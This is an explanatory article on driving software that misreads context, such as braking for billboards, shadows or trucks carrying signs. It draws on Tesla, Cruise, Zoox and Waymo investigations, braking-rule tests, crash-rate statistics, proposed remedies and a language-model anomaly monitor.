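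Few of these incidents look like context errors. Many drivers described sunny roads with shadows, which suggests that the software detected an obstacle where there was none. Some of the behaviour was also consistent with Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. The best candidates for context errors are slowdowns on two-lane roads, which made up about a third of the total in a Washington Post analysis published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Some happened as a truck came the other way in its own lane, where the car had no need to react to it. The software may have misjudged whether the truck posed a danger, or it may have put the truck in the wrong place, and drivers' complaints don't contain enough information to tell which.

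NHTSA closed the case because of "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers". It added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect exists.

### Two robotaxi recalls

Needless braking by robotaxis did injure people. The table compares the Tesla case with investigations of Cruise and of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company.

| Company | System | Vehicles | What NHTSA counted | Crashes | Injuries | Outcome |
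|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Driver assistance | 695,000 | 25,900 reported incidents | 0 | 0 | Closed without a recall, June 2026 |
| Cruise | Automated driving system | 1,194 | 7,632 hard-braking events, justified or not | 10 | 4 | Recall, August 2024 |
| Zoox | Automated driving system | 258 | 4 collisions | 4 | 3 | Recall, March 2025 |

In the Cruise case, NHTSA (2024) counted every event above certain thresholds, such as a rate of deceleration, without judging whether the car had a good reason to brake. Ten crashes among 7,632 events is about one in 760, but the crash rate for needless braking alone could be higher or lower. All four injuries were in crashes that involved a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or a motorcyclist. Cruise disagreed that a recall was necessary but filed one to resolve the investigation, according to Insurance Journal (2024).

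Cruise gave three causes in its recall. The software could wrongly predict the path of someone following closely, the car's sensors could become less precise when that person was very near, or the software could react wrongly to "a perceived risk ahead". The third cause is broad enough to include a context error, but Cruise did not mention any sign, signal or picture.

In one Zoox case, a motorcyclist weaved through traffic, came up quickly behind the car and crossed from its left side to its right. According to Zoox, the software "incorrectly anticipated a collision and braked unnecessarily hard". Braking is a poor response to someone approaching from behind because it brings them closer. NHTSA's recall letter named one other situation, in which a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk. Both are context errors only in a loose sense, because the car detected a real person and misjudged where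 that person was going, not whether a sign or signal applied.

In its published findings, NHTSA attributes none of these 14 crashes to a misread sign, signal or picture. This does not rule out such crashes, because the investigators were looking for cars that braked too hard, and the public summaries rarely describe how the software interpreted the scene.

### How a needless stop leads to a crash

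Suppose two cars travel at 30 m/s (67 mph), 30 metres apart. The first brakes at 6 m/s², and the driver behind reacts 1.5 seconds later and brakes just as hard. By then the first car is 9 m/s slower. Both now slow at the same rate, so the second car keeps closing at 9 m/s. The gap in metres, *t* seconds after the first car starts to brake, is:

30 − 3*t*² + 3(*t* − 1.5)² = 36.75 − 9*t*

The cars collide after about 4.1 seconds. The first is then moving at 5.5 m/s and the second at 14.5 m/s, so the closing speed is 9 m/s, or about 20 mph.

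If the driver behind copies the first car's braking after a delay, the total gap lost is easy to work out:

gap lost = speed lost by the first car × reaction delay

If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, a full stop from 30 m/s uses up 30 × 1.5 = 45 metres of the gap, which is more than the cars had. A slowdown of 20 mph, the upper end of the typical Tesla complaint, uses up only about 13 metres, which helps explain how owners could report thousands of slowdowns and no collisions. But if the driver behind is looking at a phone and takes 3.5 seconds to react, the same slowdown uses up 31 metres, and the cars touch.

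By this measure, a car that wrongly stops for a stop sign is more dangerous than one that brakes briefly for a shadow, because it loses all its speed. Even from 35 mph, the speed of the Tesla that stopped for a billboard, a full stop takes about 23 metres.

### Are automated vehicles hit from behind more often?

The evidence mostly suggests that Waymo's robotaxis don't brake needlessly much more often than people do. If they did, other drivers should run into them more often. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that other vehicles rear-ended driverless Waymos 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven vehicles in the same areas. Waymos ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human-driven vehicles did.

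The one exception is that Waymo's cars were struck from behind slightly more often in Phoenix, according to ScienceBlog's account of a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers. The study covered 56.7 million miles to January 2025.

Waymo's own safety page, with figures to June 2026, lists 88 front-to-rear crashes with a reported injury, whichever vehicle was in front. Human drivers would have had 169 such crashes over the same distance. These crashes still make up about 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 17% for human drivers, because Waymo's other kinds of crash are even further below the human figure.

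These figures make it unlikely that needless braking has made Waymos more likely to be hit from behind overall, but they cannot show how often it caused such a crash. In September 2025, for instance, a motorcyclist in Phoenix ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after an oncoming car hit him, as the Arizona news site Tucson.com reports in *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. The report does not explain why the Waymo was slower than the motorcycle, or whether it was braking.

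### What the emergency-braking rule tests

The American safety rule *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR) includes tests for needless braking. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not braked enough.

The rule has two tests for false activation, both in daylight at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a 25-millimetre-thick steel plate like those road crews lay over trenches. In the other, it drives through a 4.5-metre gap between two parked cars. The tester runs each test both with and without pressing the brake pedal. The car fails if the system adds 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more of deceleration to any braking by the driver.

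Both are reasonable but limited tests of context. A metal plate reflects radar strongly and parked cars are real obstacles, but neither is in the car's path. The test conditions exclude most of the scenes that have misled cars on real roads. The car may not pass under overhead signs, bridges or gantries during a test, and nothing else may stand within 7.4 metres of its path. The tests also include no billboards, trucks carrying signs, or road signs that could be mistaken for vehicles.

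The limit is also fairly generous. A car that brakes at just under 0.25 g for two seconds still passes, though it loses about 11 mph, which is within the range of the Tesla complaints. The rule didn't cover those complaints anyway, because they concerned cruise control and steering assistance, which NHTSA treated as separate from emergency braking.

The rule's other requirements make unnecessary braking harder to avoid. A car must stop without touching a stationary vehicle from speeds of up to 80 km/h on its own, and up to 100 km/h if the driver also brakes. To stop in time, a car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a deceleration *a* must start braking at least *v* ÷ 2*a* seconds before it would hit the obstacle. At 9 m/s², that is about 0.6 seconds at 40 km/h and 1.2 seconds at 80 km/h. At the higher speed the system has to brake earlier, when the driver may still be about to steer around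 the obstacle, so it will sometimes brake when there would have been no collision.

Carmakers have made much the same complaint. John Bozzella, who leads their main American trade group, warned that the present rule would make cars behave unpredictably and erratically, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a French translation of a Reuters report. The group sued in January 2025. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explains that the court put the case on hold that February. The case is still pending.

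The rule currently applies to large manufacturers from 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving that date to 1 September 2031, citing tests in which 2025 models struggled at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). Small manufacturers would have until 2032. Safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. The extension is still only a proposal, although some trade reports, including FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, describe it as settled.

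This rule does not cover heavy trucks. NHTSA has been investigating false braking in certain Freightliner trucks since May 2023, after 18 complaints, and some of those trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane, according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected*.

### Crash rates for a whole fleet

The case for robotaxis is based on total crashes. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, which is 82% fewer, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. Waymo counts its crashes regardless of who was at fault.

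Waymo calculates the human rate from police records and official mileage for passenger vehicles on the same kinds of road, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that it assumes people don't report to the police. Without that last adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

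IIHS instead sorted crashes by whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Companies with automated vehicles must report crashes to NHTSA under a 2021 federal order, and many of the reports describe trivial contact. Teoh and colleagues read the reports for July 2021 to December 2024 and judged that 22% of the crashes met or might have met the police-call test. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers. The comparison covers 50 million Waymo miles and 222 billion human miles, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), and the rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

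The results vary more by city. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures are compatible, but they show how much the percentage depends on the method. IIHS counted all crashes serious enough to report, while Waymo counted only those with injuries, and the two analyses covered different years and made different adjustments.

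The IIHS study is not fully independent, because its crash reports and mileage both come from Waymo. Judging what a reasonable person would report is also subjective, although at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case or settle it in discussion.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports another objection from critics, that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the result mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. This is a fair point about what causes the difference, but it matters less to a cyclist, who shares the road with those old cars and distracted drivers.

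Empty cars are another possible source of bias. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, and an empty car has fewer people to injure. Even if half of all Waymo's miles were empty and no crash in those miles could count as an injury crash, correcting for this would double Waymo's rate to 1.34, still 64% below the human rate. The real effect must be smaller, because empty cars can injure pedestrians and people in other vehicles. Waymo's rate of crashes in which an airbag deploys in any vehicle, which depends much less on passengers, is also 82% below the human rate.

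Together, the two comparisons are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash considerably less than human drivers on city streets. They provide little evidence about freeways, which both leave out of the human figures, and none about other companies, most of which do not publish their mileage.

### How a rare error disappears in a good average

According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that overall safety figures can be used as public relations and to play down unusual cases. He and Waymo can both be right, as a worked example shows.

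Suppose a fleet meets a truck carrying traffic lights once every million miles, and its cars stop for the truck every time, while human drivers never do. (These figures are invented.) If one needless stop in 760 leads to a crash, as with Cruise's hard-braking events, this error causes one crash in 760 million miles, or about a third of a crash over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Human drivers would have had more than 1,000 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo had about 182, so the error would make no visible difference to the comparison, even though the cars made it every time they met such a truck.

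Much of the dispute about robotaxi safety comes from this difference in what people count. Waymo divides crashes by miles, which is the right measure for judging whether a ride is safer than driving. School districts and regulators count violations because they want to find fixable faults, and that measure suits their purpose. A Waymo that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash total, even if a child was about to cross.

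Raw crash counts can also overstate the harm. Infobae cites federal records of 797 crashes involving Waymos in six months, which seems at odds with a claim of 82% fewer. But in about 41% of the vehicle crashes that Waymo reports, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

Errors can also cluster even when the average rate is low. Cars with the same software can repeat an error many times in one place, as the Waymos in the Phoenix work zone did.

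### How many clean miles are enough?

Could a company show that its cars never make a particular error simply by driving a long way without one? It can only put a limit on the rate. If crashes of some kind happen independently at an average rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set that chance to 5%:

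e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3 and *r* ≈ 3/*n*

If a fleet drives *n* miles without a certain type of crash, the 95% upper bound on the rate of that crash is 3/*n* per mile. If the true rate were any higher, the fleet would have less than a 5% chance of driving that far without one. To show that a type of crash happens less than once in 10 million miles, a fleet therefore needs to drive 30 million miles without one. If one crash occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the fleet needs 47 million miles to show the same thing.

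Waymo reports no crashes with a serious injury in 8.6 million miles in the Atlanta area, and its page lists this as 100% fewer than human drivers. But the upper bound on its rate is 3 ÷ 8.6, or about 0.35 per million miles, which is higher than the human rate of 0.22. Average human drivers would have had only about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and would have had none about 15% of the time. In Los Angeles, where Waymo had no such crashes in 67 million miles, the upper bound is 0.045 against a human rate of 0.15, which is strong evidence that Waymo's rate there is lower.

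The calculation also assumes that nothing important changes. Miles driven before a software update are weaker evidence afterwards, because an update can introduce a new fault, as Waymo's August 2025 release did with school buses. The miles must include the situation in question, so thirty million miles on roads without school buses are no evidence of how a vehicle responds to a stop arm.

Context errors would be better measured per encounter than per mile. The same formula applies, so 3,000 consecutive encounters with stopped school buses without a violation would put the error rate below one in 1,000. A large fleet could collect that many encounters fairly quickly, and the result would be far more informative about stop arms than another 100 million miles of ordinary driving.

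### What incident reports leave out

The federal reporting order covers crashes, so no one has to report a car that brakes hard for a picture on a bus but hits nothing, or one that drives past a stop arm without touching anyone. One of the four Zoox collisions was also not reportable under the order, and NHTSA (2025) counted it only because the agency had asked Zoox for its hard-braking data.

The order has also become less demanding. At first companies had to report any physical contact, but since 16 June 2025 the thresholds have been closer to those for police reports, according to Teoh and colleagues. The change makes the reports easier to compare with human crashes, but it also makes a light bump from behind after a needless stop more likely to go unrecorded. There is still no national requirement to report mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

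Crashes that an automated vehicle causes without being hit are even harder to count. If a robotaxi stops for no reason and the two cars behind it collide, the company may have to report the crash. But Waymo includes a crash in its comparison only if something hit the Waymo, because police records do not list vehicles that nobody touched. Those records also leave out human drivers who brake for no reason, cause a crash behind them and drive away.

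Reports also rarely record why the software acted as it did. A crash report may describe how a car slowed and a van hit it, without mentioning that the car slowed because its software misread an advertisement as a stop sign. The companies have the sensor logs that could show the reason, but no rule requires them to publish a count of needless stops or missed signals. Cruise's 7,632 events became public only through a federal investigation, and even then nobody published how many were mistakes.

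## Can more data, maps, rules and human helpers prevent them?

Developers have several ways to reduce context errors, but most of them trade one kind of error for another.

| Remedy | Error it can prevent | Error it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| More labelled examples | Stopping for billboards like those in training | Ignoring a real sign that resembles them |
| Maps | Stopping for a sign on a billboard | Driving past a new or temporary sign |
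| Motion and depth checks | Braking for a picture of a person | Ignoring a sign that a road worker carries |
| Links between signs and lanes | Stopping for a side road's sign | Ignoring a sign linked to the wrong lane |
| Hand-written exceptions | Blocking a bus | Passing a bus that is loading children |
| Remote staff | Misjudging a scene the software finds doubtful | Acting on a wrong answer, or blocking traffic while waiting for one |
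| Driving restrictions | Any error on the excluded roads | None there, but the company loses the service |

### Collecting rare examples

At a computer vision conference in 2020, Karpathy showed stop signs from Tesla's data that do not always require a stop, including signs on swinging gates. Roboflow, which sells computer vision tools, quotes him as saying that a company with customers is "forced to go through the long tail", meaning the many situations that are each rare.

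Whether a company can collect enough pictures of a scene depends on how rare the scene is. Suppose a million cars each drive 30 miles a day. Together they would encounter a scene that occurs once per million miles about 30 times a day, which is plenty for training, but one that occurs once per billion miles only about 11 times a year. A smaller fleet may never encounter the rarer scene. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles would have had only a 24% chance of including it.

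Even if annotators record whether each sign applied, a network can learn the wrong rule from unbalanced data. If the data contains 10,000 stop signs on billboards, labeled "ignore", and 200 held by road workers, labeled "obey", a network that ignores every stop sign without a post scores 98%, but a car relying on it would drive past every worker's sign. Developers can catch this by scoring the two groups separately.

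### Generating scenes that nobody recorded

A world model is a network that learns from a large amount of video and produces realistic scenes that respond to the car's actions. Waymo (2026) adapted Genie 3, a world model from Google DeepMind, to produce camera images with matching lidar data. Engineers can describe a scene in words, or rearrange the road, the other road users and the traffic lights. They can also change what the car did in a recorded drive and see what would have followed. Waymo's example scenes include an elephant, a tornado and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex. Nvidia offers similar models to other developers under the name Cosmos.

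An engineer could easily have a world model generate a scene with a truck full of traffic lights, but would have to think of it first. Someone must also decide what the car should do, because the world model supplies only the scene. The generated sensor data may also be wrong. Waymo's model learns about rare events from ordinary video, which contains no lidar measurements, so the lidar data it generates for something like deep water is partly extrapolated.

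Waymo's February 2026 announcement gave no figure for how much simulation had improved its driving. One of the simulated scenes it showed was a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Two months later, a Waymo drove into the flooded road in San Antonio. The ability to simulate floods did not prevent that error, though Waymo may never have used the simulated flood for training, and a cul-de-sac is quite different from a 40 mph road.

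### Doubting a sign that is not on the map

How much the software should doubt a sign missing from its map depends on how often such signs turn out to be real. If running a real sign is again 10 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should drive on only if, among the unmapped signs it meets, those that do not apply outnumber the real ones by more than 10 to 1. That ratio is unlikely in a city where road crews put up temporary signs every day, so the software needs other evidence as well.

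A map works better against a mistake that recurs in one place. After the first needless stop for Weedman's billboard, Tesla could in principle have recorded the billboard's position and sent the correction to every car. The correction would not help with a stop sign on a truck, and it could make a car miss a real sign if a road worker later held one up in front of the billboard.

Maps also help prevent some misses, such as driving past a traffic light that a lorry hides or that has lost power. They are less useful for a lane that closed ten minutes ago. Waymo's changes in June 2026 included identifying planned roadworks in advance, but that does not cover sudden closures caused by a crash or a burst water main.

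### Motion, depth and agreement between sensors

If the car had lidar, depth measurements could have prevented its emergency stop for the actors pictured on the London bus. The printed actors were exactly as far away as the panel, whereas real people standing in front of the bus would have been closer. Depth is less helpful with stop signs because real ones are flat too. The software would have to notice that a sign on a billboard is part of a larger flat surface, whereas a sign on a post usually has open air behind it.

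When the camera and another sensor disagree, the developer has to choose which to trust. In one experiment on a closed road, a Tesla Model X with radar slowed from 18 to 14 mph for an image of a pedestrian that researchers had projected onto the road, although the image had no depth. A carmaker may prefer that the car slow for a false image, because a car that dismisses a real pedestrian can kill someone.

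According to *bAdvertisement* (2022), a study of road signs hidden in printed advertisements, commercial driver-assistance systems took no account of a sign's colour or surroundings. GhostBusters, a defence against projected signs that researchers published in 2020, does examine the surroundings. After a detector finds a sign, four small networks each check one property:

- Context: whether a sign belongs in this place, judged from the surroundings with the sign itself masked out.
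- Surface: whether the face looks like a sign or like bricks or leaves.
- Light: whether the sign is unusually bright.
- Depth: how parts of the picture shift as the car moves, which indicates how far away they are.

A final network combines the four results and decides whether the sign is real. The researchers trained the context network on pictures of roads with the centre covered, so it had to learn from the surroundings alone. The covered part had contained a sign in only some of the pictures.

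GhostBusters detected 99.4% of projected signs at a setting where it rejected no real signs. A single network trained for the same task detected 97.6%. GhostBusters took about 1.2 milliseconds to check each sign, which is fast enough for a moving car.

However, the test was fairly easy. The projections fell on only nine surfaces, and the 5,108 test images came from the same collection as the training images. If half of the test images showed real signs, a system with a perfect score could still wrongly reject up to about one in 850 real signs (3 ÷ 2,554). A car may pass 850 signs in a few days.

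A printed billboard in daylight would also be harder to catch, because its light and surface look normal. The context network might still reject the stop sign on it, but if the network was trained mainly on signs on posts, it might also reject real signs that aren't on posts, such as a school bus's stop arm or a worker's hand-held sign.

### Learning which sign governs which lane

Some researchers train networks on applicability itself. OpenLane-V2, a public dataset from 2023, records which lanes each traffic light or road sign governs. A network trained on it has to find the lanes and the signs and then fill in a grid, with a 1 where a sign governs a lane and a 0 where it does not:

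| | Left-turn lane | Straight-ahead lane |
|---|---|---|
| Left-arrow light | 1 | 0 |
| Main light | 0 | 1 |
| Traffic light carried on a truck | 0 | 0 |

(The last row is an illustration and does not come from the dataset.)

Such links would let a planner ignore a side road's stop sign without ignoring stop signs in general. The early models scored much lower on these links than on finding the lights and signs, partly because a link counts as correct only if the network has also found the sign and the lane correctly.

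The truck remains difficult even for this method. On ordinary roads, nearly every visible traffic light governs some lane, so a network sees few examples of lights that govern none. It may then link the light on the truck to the lane below it, which is the car's own. A wrong link can also make a car run a real red light, if it assigns its own light to the next lane.

### Exceptions written by hand

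Engineers can write a rule for a known case and inspect it afterwards, which is much harder with a trained network. But rules interact, and *n* rules form *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs that might conflict, so 20 rules have 190 pairs and 100 rules have 4,950.

Waymo's school-bus violations came partly from a conflict between keeping out of a bus's way and waiting for its stop arm. Better sensors would not have fixed this. Waymo said the sensors its cars use to detect people and avoid collisions "remained fully functional" as the cars passed the buses, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*.

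### Asking a person

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo then paused its service and instructed the cars to pull over.

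A small excess of requests is enough to cause long delays. Suppose ten workers each take 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 20 a minute. If 25 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the newest has to wait:

150 ÷ 20 = 7.5 minutes

These figures are invented. On a normal day, cars ask for help at different times because they meet different problems. A power cut gives them all the same problem at once, so a company that staffs for an average day will have too few helpers.

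In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculates about other possible causes. The cars may have lost their wireless connection or rejected every suggestion the remote workers made. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, so workers who handled each car separately may have freed them in the wrong order. Smith also says that a car that stops in a live traffic lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3 instead of Level 4.

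Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. Sending fewer requests to human helpers shortens the queues, but it also gives people fewer chances to notice something unusual. During this outage, police officers directed traffic at some junctions, where treating the dark light as a four-way stop would have been wrong.

Remote workers also make mistakes, as one did on East Oltorf Street in Austin, and the software can allow for this. Suppose a car is 95% sure that a school bus has active signals, so the odds are 19 to 1, and that remote workers answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After the worker answers "No", the odds become:

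19 × (0.02 ÷ 0.98) ≈ 0.39

That still leaves a 28% chance that the signals are active. If passing a loading bus is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should go only when the chance is below about 1%, so it should wait. A second "No" from another worker would reduce the chance to about 0.8%, just low enough to proceed, but only if the two answers were independent. They might not be, because both workers might be looking at the same poor picture. Asking twice would also double the number of requests, which would be a particular problem during a power cut.

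School Bus Fleet reports that a US Senate investigation has raised concerns about how companies use remote staff.

### Keeping cars off difficult roads

Keeping a car off freeways prevents it from misreading freeway work zones, and restrictions like this are the only remedy that works even when nobody understands the cause of an error. Waymo had offered freeway rides in five of its 15 metropolitan areas and suspended them all in November 2026, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). It still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it can continue to gather data there.

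Narrower restrictions are less reliable because the company has to know in advance where the danger will be. It can use a weather forecast to keep cars away from roads that often flood, but a restriction on planned roadworks does not cover an unplanned closure. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The department will lift its ban only when Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to work zones and emergency vehicles.

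### Do the rare cases ever run out?

Developers generally treat context errors as a shrinking list of problems. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, called the September 2025 school bus violation an "edge case". A spokesperson told Engadget that the November 2026 recalls were "standard steps" in refining the technology as the company moved into more complex driving. The analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) supports part of this view. It found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although the number of crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars.

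Three critics expect new cases to keep appearing. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks handle scenes similar to their training data well and others unpredictably, so a network that has learned thousands of combinations can still fail on an unfamiliar one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks emphasises the common sense that people use in odd situations, and regards remote staff as a sign that robotaxis still depend on it. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former safety adviser to NHTSA, argues that a network's probability estimates cannot replace human judgement under uncertainty.

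The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because rare cases can become less frequent with every update and still never run out. For example, two fleets could each meet one strange scene every 10,000 miles. The first faces 100 kinds of strange scene, each occurring once per million miles, while the second faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per billion miles. Whenever a fleet meets a new kind, its engineers permanently fix how the vehicles handle it.

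After 10 million miles, the first fleet has almost certainly encountered all 100 kinds and been fixed to handle them. The second fleet has encountered only 1% of its 100,000. Even after Waymo's 271.3 million miles, it would have encountered about 24%, so about three quarters of the strange scenes on its roads would still be new to it. Its engineers could truthfully report steady progress even though critics would be right that the work was far from finished.

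Waymo's recalls are the best public evidence of which world is closer to the real one. *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* (Popa, 2026) reports that the June 2026 recall was the company's sixth. Waymo had therefore issued four by February, when it had driven nearly 200 million miles, and two more over roughly the next 70 million. Recalls per mile show no sign of a decline, but there are few recalls to compare, and the company had only recently started carrying passengers on freeways. A recall also depends on a decision to file one, so the count is a poor measure of how often the cars make mistakes.

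Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) lists a towed vehicle and a pole among the causes of earlier Waymo recalls. None of the five recalls since December 2025 concerns either, so those repairs may have lasted. The repairs for school buses and work zones did not last, and Koopman agrees about the school buses in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*.

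This is a problem for the developers' argument, which assumes that a fixed error stays fixed. It does not fully fit the critics' argument either, because school buses and work zones are common. Waymo had anticipated two of the problems that later led to the ban. Baron reports that when the company opened its freeway service, its engineering director, Pierre Kreitmann, named construction and police activity among the things that can be different on freeways.

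The critics could reply that the term "work zone" covers thousands of different arrangements of cones, signs and vehicles. That is plausible, but the same argument is less convincing for school buses, which look much alike and use standard signals. Conflicting priorities and a wrong answer from a remote worker explain the known school bus failures better than novelty does.

### Searching for situations nobody has listed

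ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise when no part has failed, requires developers to make known hazardous scenarios safer and to search for ones that nobody has listed.

One way to search is to combine lists. Suppose engineers list 10 signs and signals, 12 things that might hold them (such as a post, a truck, a bus, a billboard or a person), 3 kinds of motion and 4 kinds of road. That gives:

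10 × 12 × 3 × 4 = 1,440 combinations

A simulator can run all of them, including a traffic light on a moving truck, even if nobody has ever filmed one. But it cannot produce a rolling roadblock unless someone has listed police cars that weave across lanes. To find surprises like this, developers need random variation in simulation, long test drives and continued monitoring after release.

They can also estimate how much they have yet to find. In a method that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, the chance that the next strange scene will be of a new kind is roughly:

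kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of strange scenes recorded

If a fleet has recorded 5,000 strange scenes, including 400 kinds that it has seen only once, the chance that the next strange scene will be of a new kind is about 8% (400 divided by 5,000). A developer could track this figure as the fleet drives more miles. A steady fall towards zero would support developers who say that more data can solve the problem, while a levelling off would support critics who expect new kinds of scene to keep appearing. The figure depends on how finely engineers divide scenes into kinds, so they would have to fix the categories beforehand.

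UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020 with Koopman as principal author, requires a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. An independent assessor checks the argument. The standard also includes long lists of hazards and common oversights that developers must consider. These lists help developers learn from other companies' surprises, but they too contain only what someone has already thought of.

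The standard therefore also requires developers to test the argument against what happens on the road. They choose measurable indicators for the argument's claims, such as how many times cars pass a loading school bus per 10,000 encounters, and set a limit for each. If the cars exceed a limit, the developer has to find out which part of the argument was wrong, even if nobody has been hurt.

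## Can a separate model that watches the scene catch them?

A monitor that runs alongside the driving software might catch some of the scenes that no list or rule covers. Since 2023, researchers have built such monitors mainly from language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, and from vision-language models. That text includes descriptions of billboards, haulage and road works, so a model trained on it may be able to work out that a stop sign on a billboard is only a picture, even if it has never been given a driving example of one.

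### Describing the road in words

Elhafsi and colleagues tested the idea in 2023 on their simulated car, the one that stopped for billboards and for traffic lights on trucks. Twice a second, an object detector compared the camera image with a long list of phrases, each of which paired an object with a place, such as "near the road". The phrases that matched became a written list of what was in view. A language model from OpenAI, text-davinci-003, then answered four questions about each item:

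- Is this common to see while driving?
- Can it influence the vehicle's behaviour?
- Can the vehicle drive safely in its presence?
- Can it cause unpredictable or unsafe manoeuvres?

The model used the answers to classify each object, and then the whole scene, as normal or anomalous. The prompt included a worked example in which a pedestrian carries a bright green balloon that the car might mistake for a green light.

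The monitor flagged 46 of the 50 anomaly sightings in the drives, or 92%. It caught 15 of 16 stop-sign pictures, 16 of 19 traffic lights on trucks, and all 15 strange objects, such as an elephant or an aeroplane in the next lane. The strange objects are the easiest kind to detect, because an elephant on a road is odd in any context. Without them, the monitor caught 31 of 35, or 89%.

The monitor also raised false alarms on 22% of ordinary observations. At two checks a second, that comes to:

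2 × 3,600 × 0.22 ≈ 1,580 false alarms an hour

Many of these would be repeats, since one puzzling building can set off several alarms in a row. The rate was 9% on ordinary drives past stop signs but 46% on ordinary drives past working traffic lights.

Most of the mistakes began with the object detector. It sometimes described a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard when there was no billboard, perhaps because the simulated lighting made the background look flat. When the team replaced the detector's descriptions with perfect ones from the simulator, the monitor flagged all 50 anomalies and the false-alarm rate fell to 8%, which is still about 580 false alarms an hour.

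The language model also made mistakes. It flagged a roadside building because the building could block the view. It also classified one stop sign on a billboard as normal, explaining that an autonomous vehicle "should be able to recognize and obey stop signs". In both cases, Elhafsi and colleagues could reverse the result by listing the same objects in a different order.

### How much of the 92% could be luck?

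Elhafsi and colleagues counted a sighting as detected if the monitor raised an alarm at any moment while the anomaly was in view. They counted false alarms separately for each half-second check. This scoring is generous to a monitor that raises many alarms. Suppose a sighting lasts five seconds, or ten checks, and a monitor raises alarms at random on 22% of checks. Its chance of at least one alarm during the sighting is:

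1 − (1 − 0.22)¹⁰ ≈ 0.92

So a monitor that ignored the road entirely could match the result, if sightings lasted about that long and its alarms were independent.

The run with perfect descriptions is better evidence that the language model was useful. The monitor caught all of the five-second sightings, while random alarms on 8% of checks would catch only about 57% of them.

### Why standard detectors fail here

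Elhafsi and colleagues compared their monitor with two standard detectors of out-of-distribution inputs. One, called SCOD, estimates how uncertain an object detector is about its own output, given the data it learned from. The other uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of ordinary drives. For a single feature it would be:

distance = |value − average| ÷ standard deviation

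| Percentage flagged | Language model | SCOD | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-sign pictures | 94 | 13 | 31 |
| Traffic lights on trucks | 84 | 63 | 47 |
| Strange objects | 100 | 7 | 67 |
| All anomalies | 92 | 30 | 48 |
| Ordinary observations (false alarms) | 22 | 7 | 21 |

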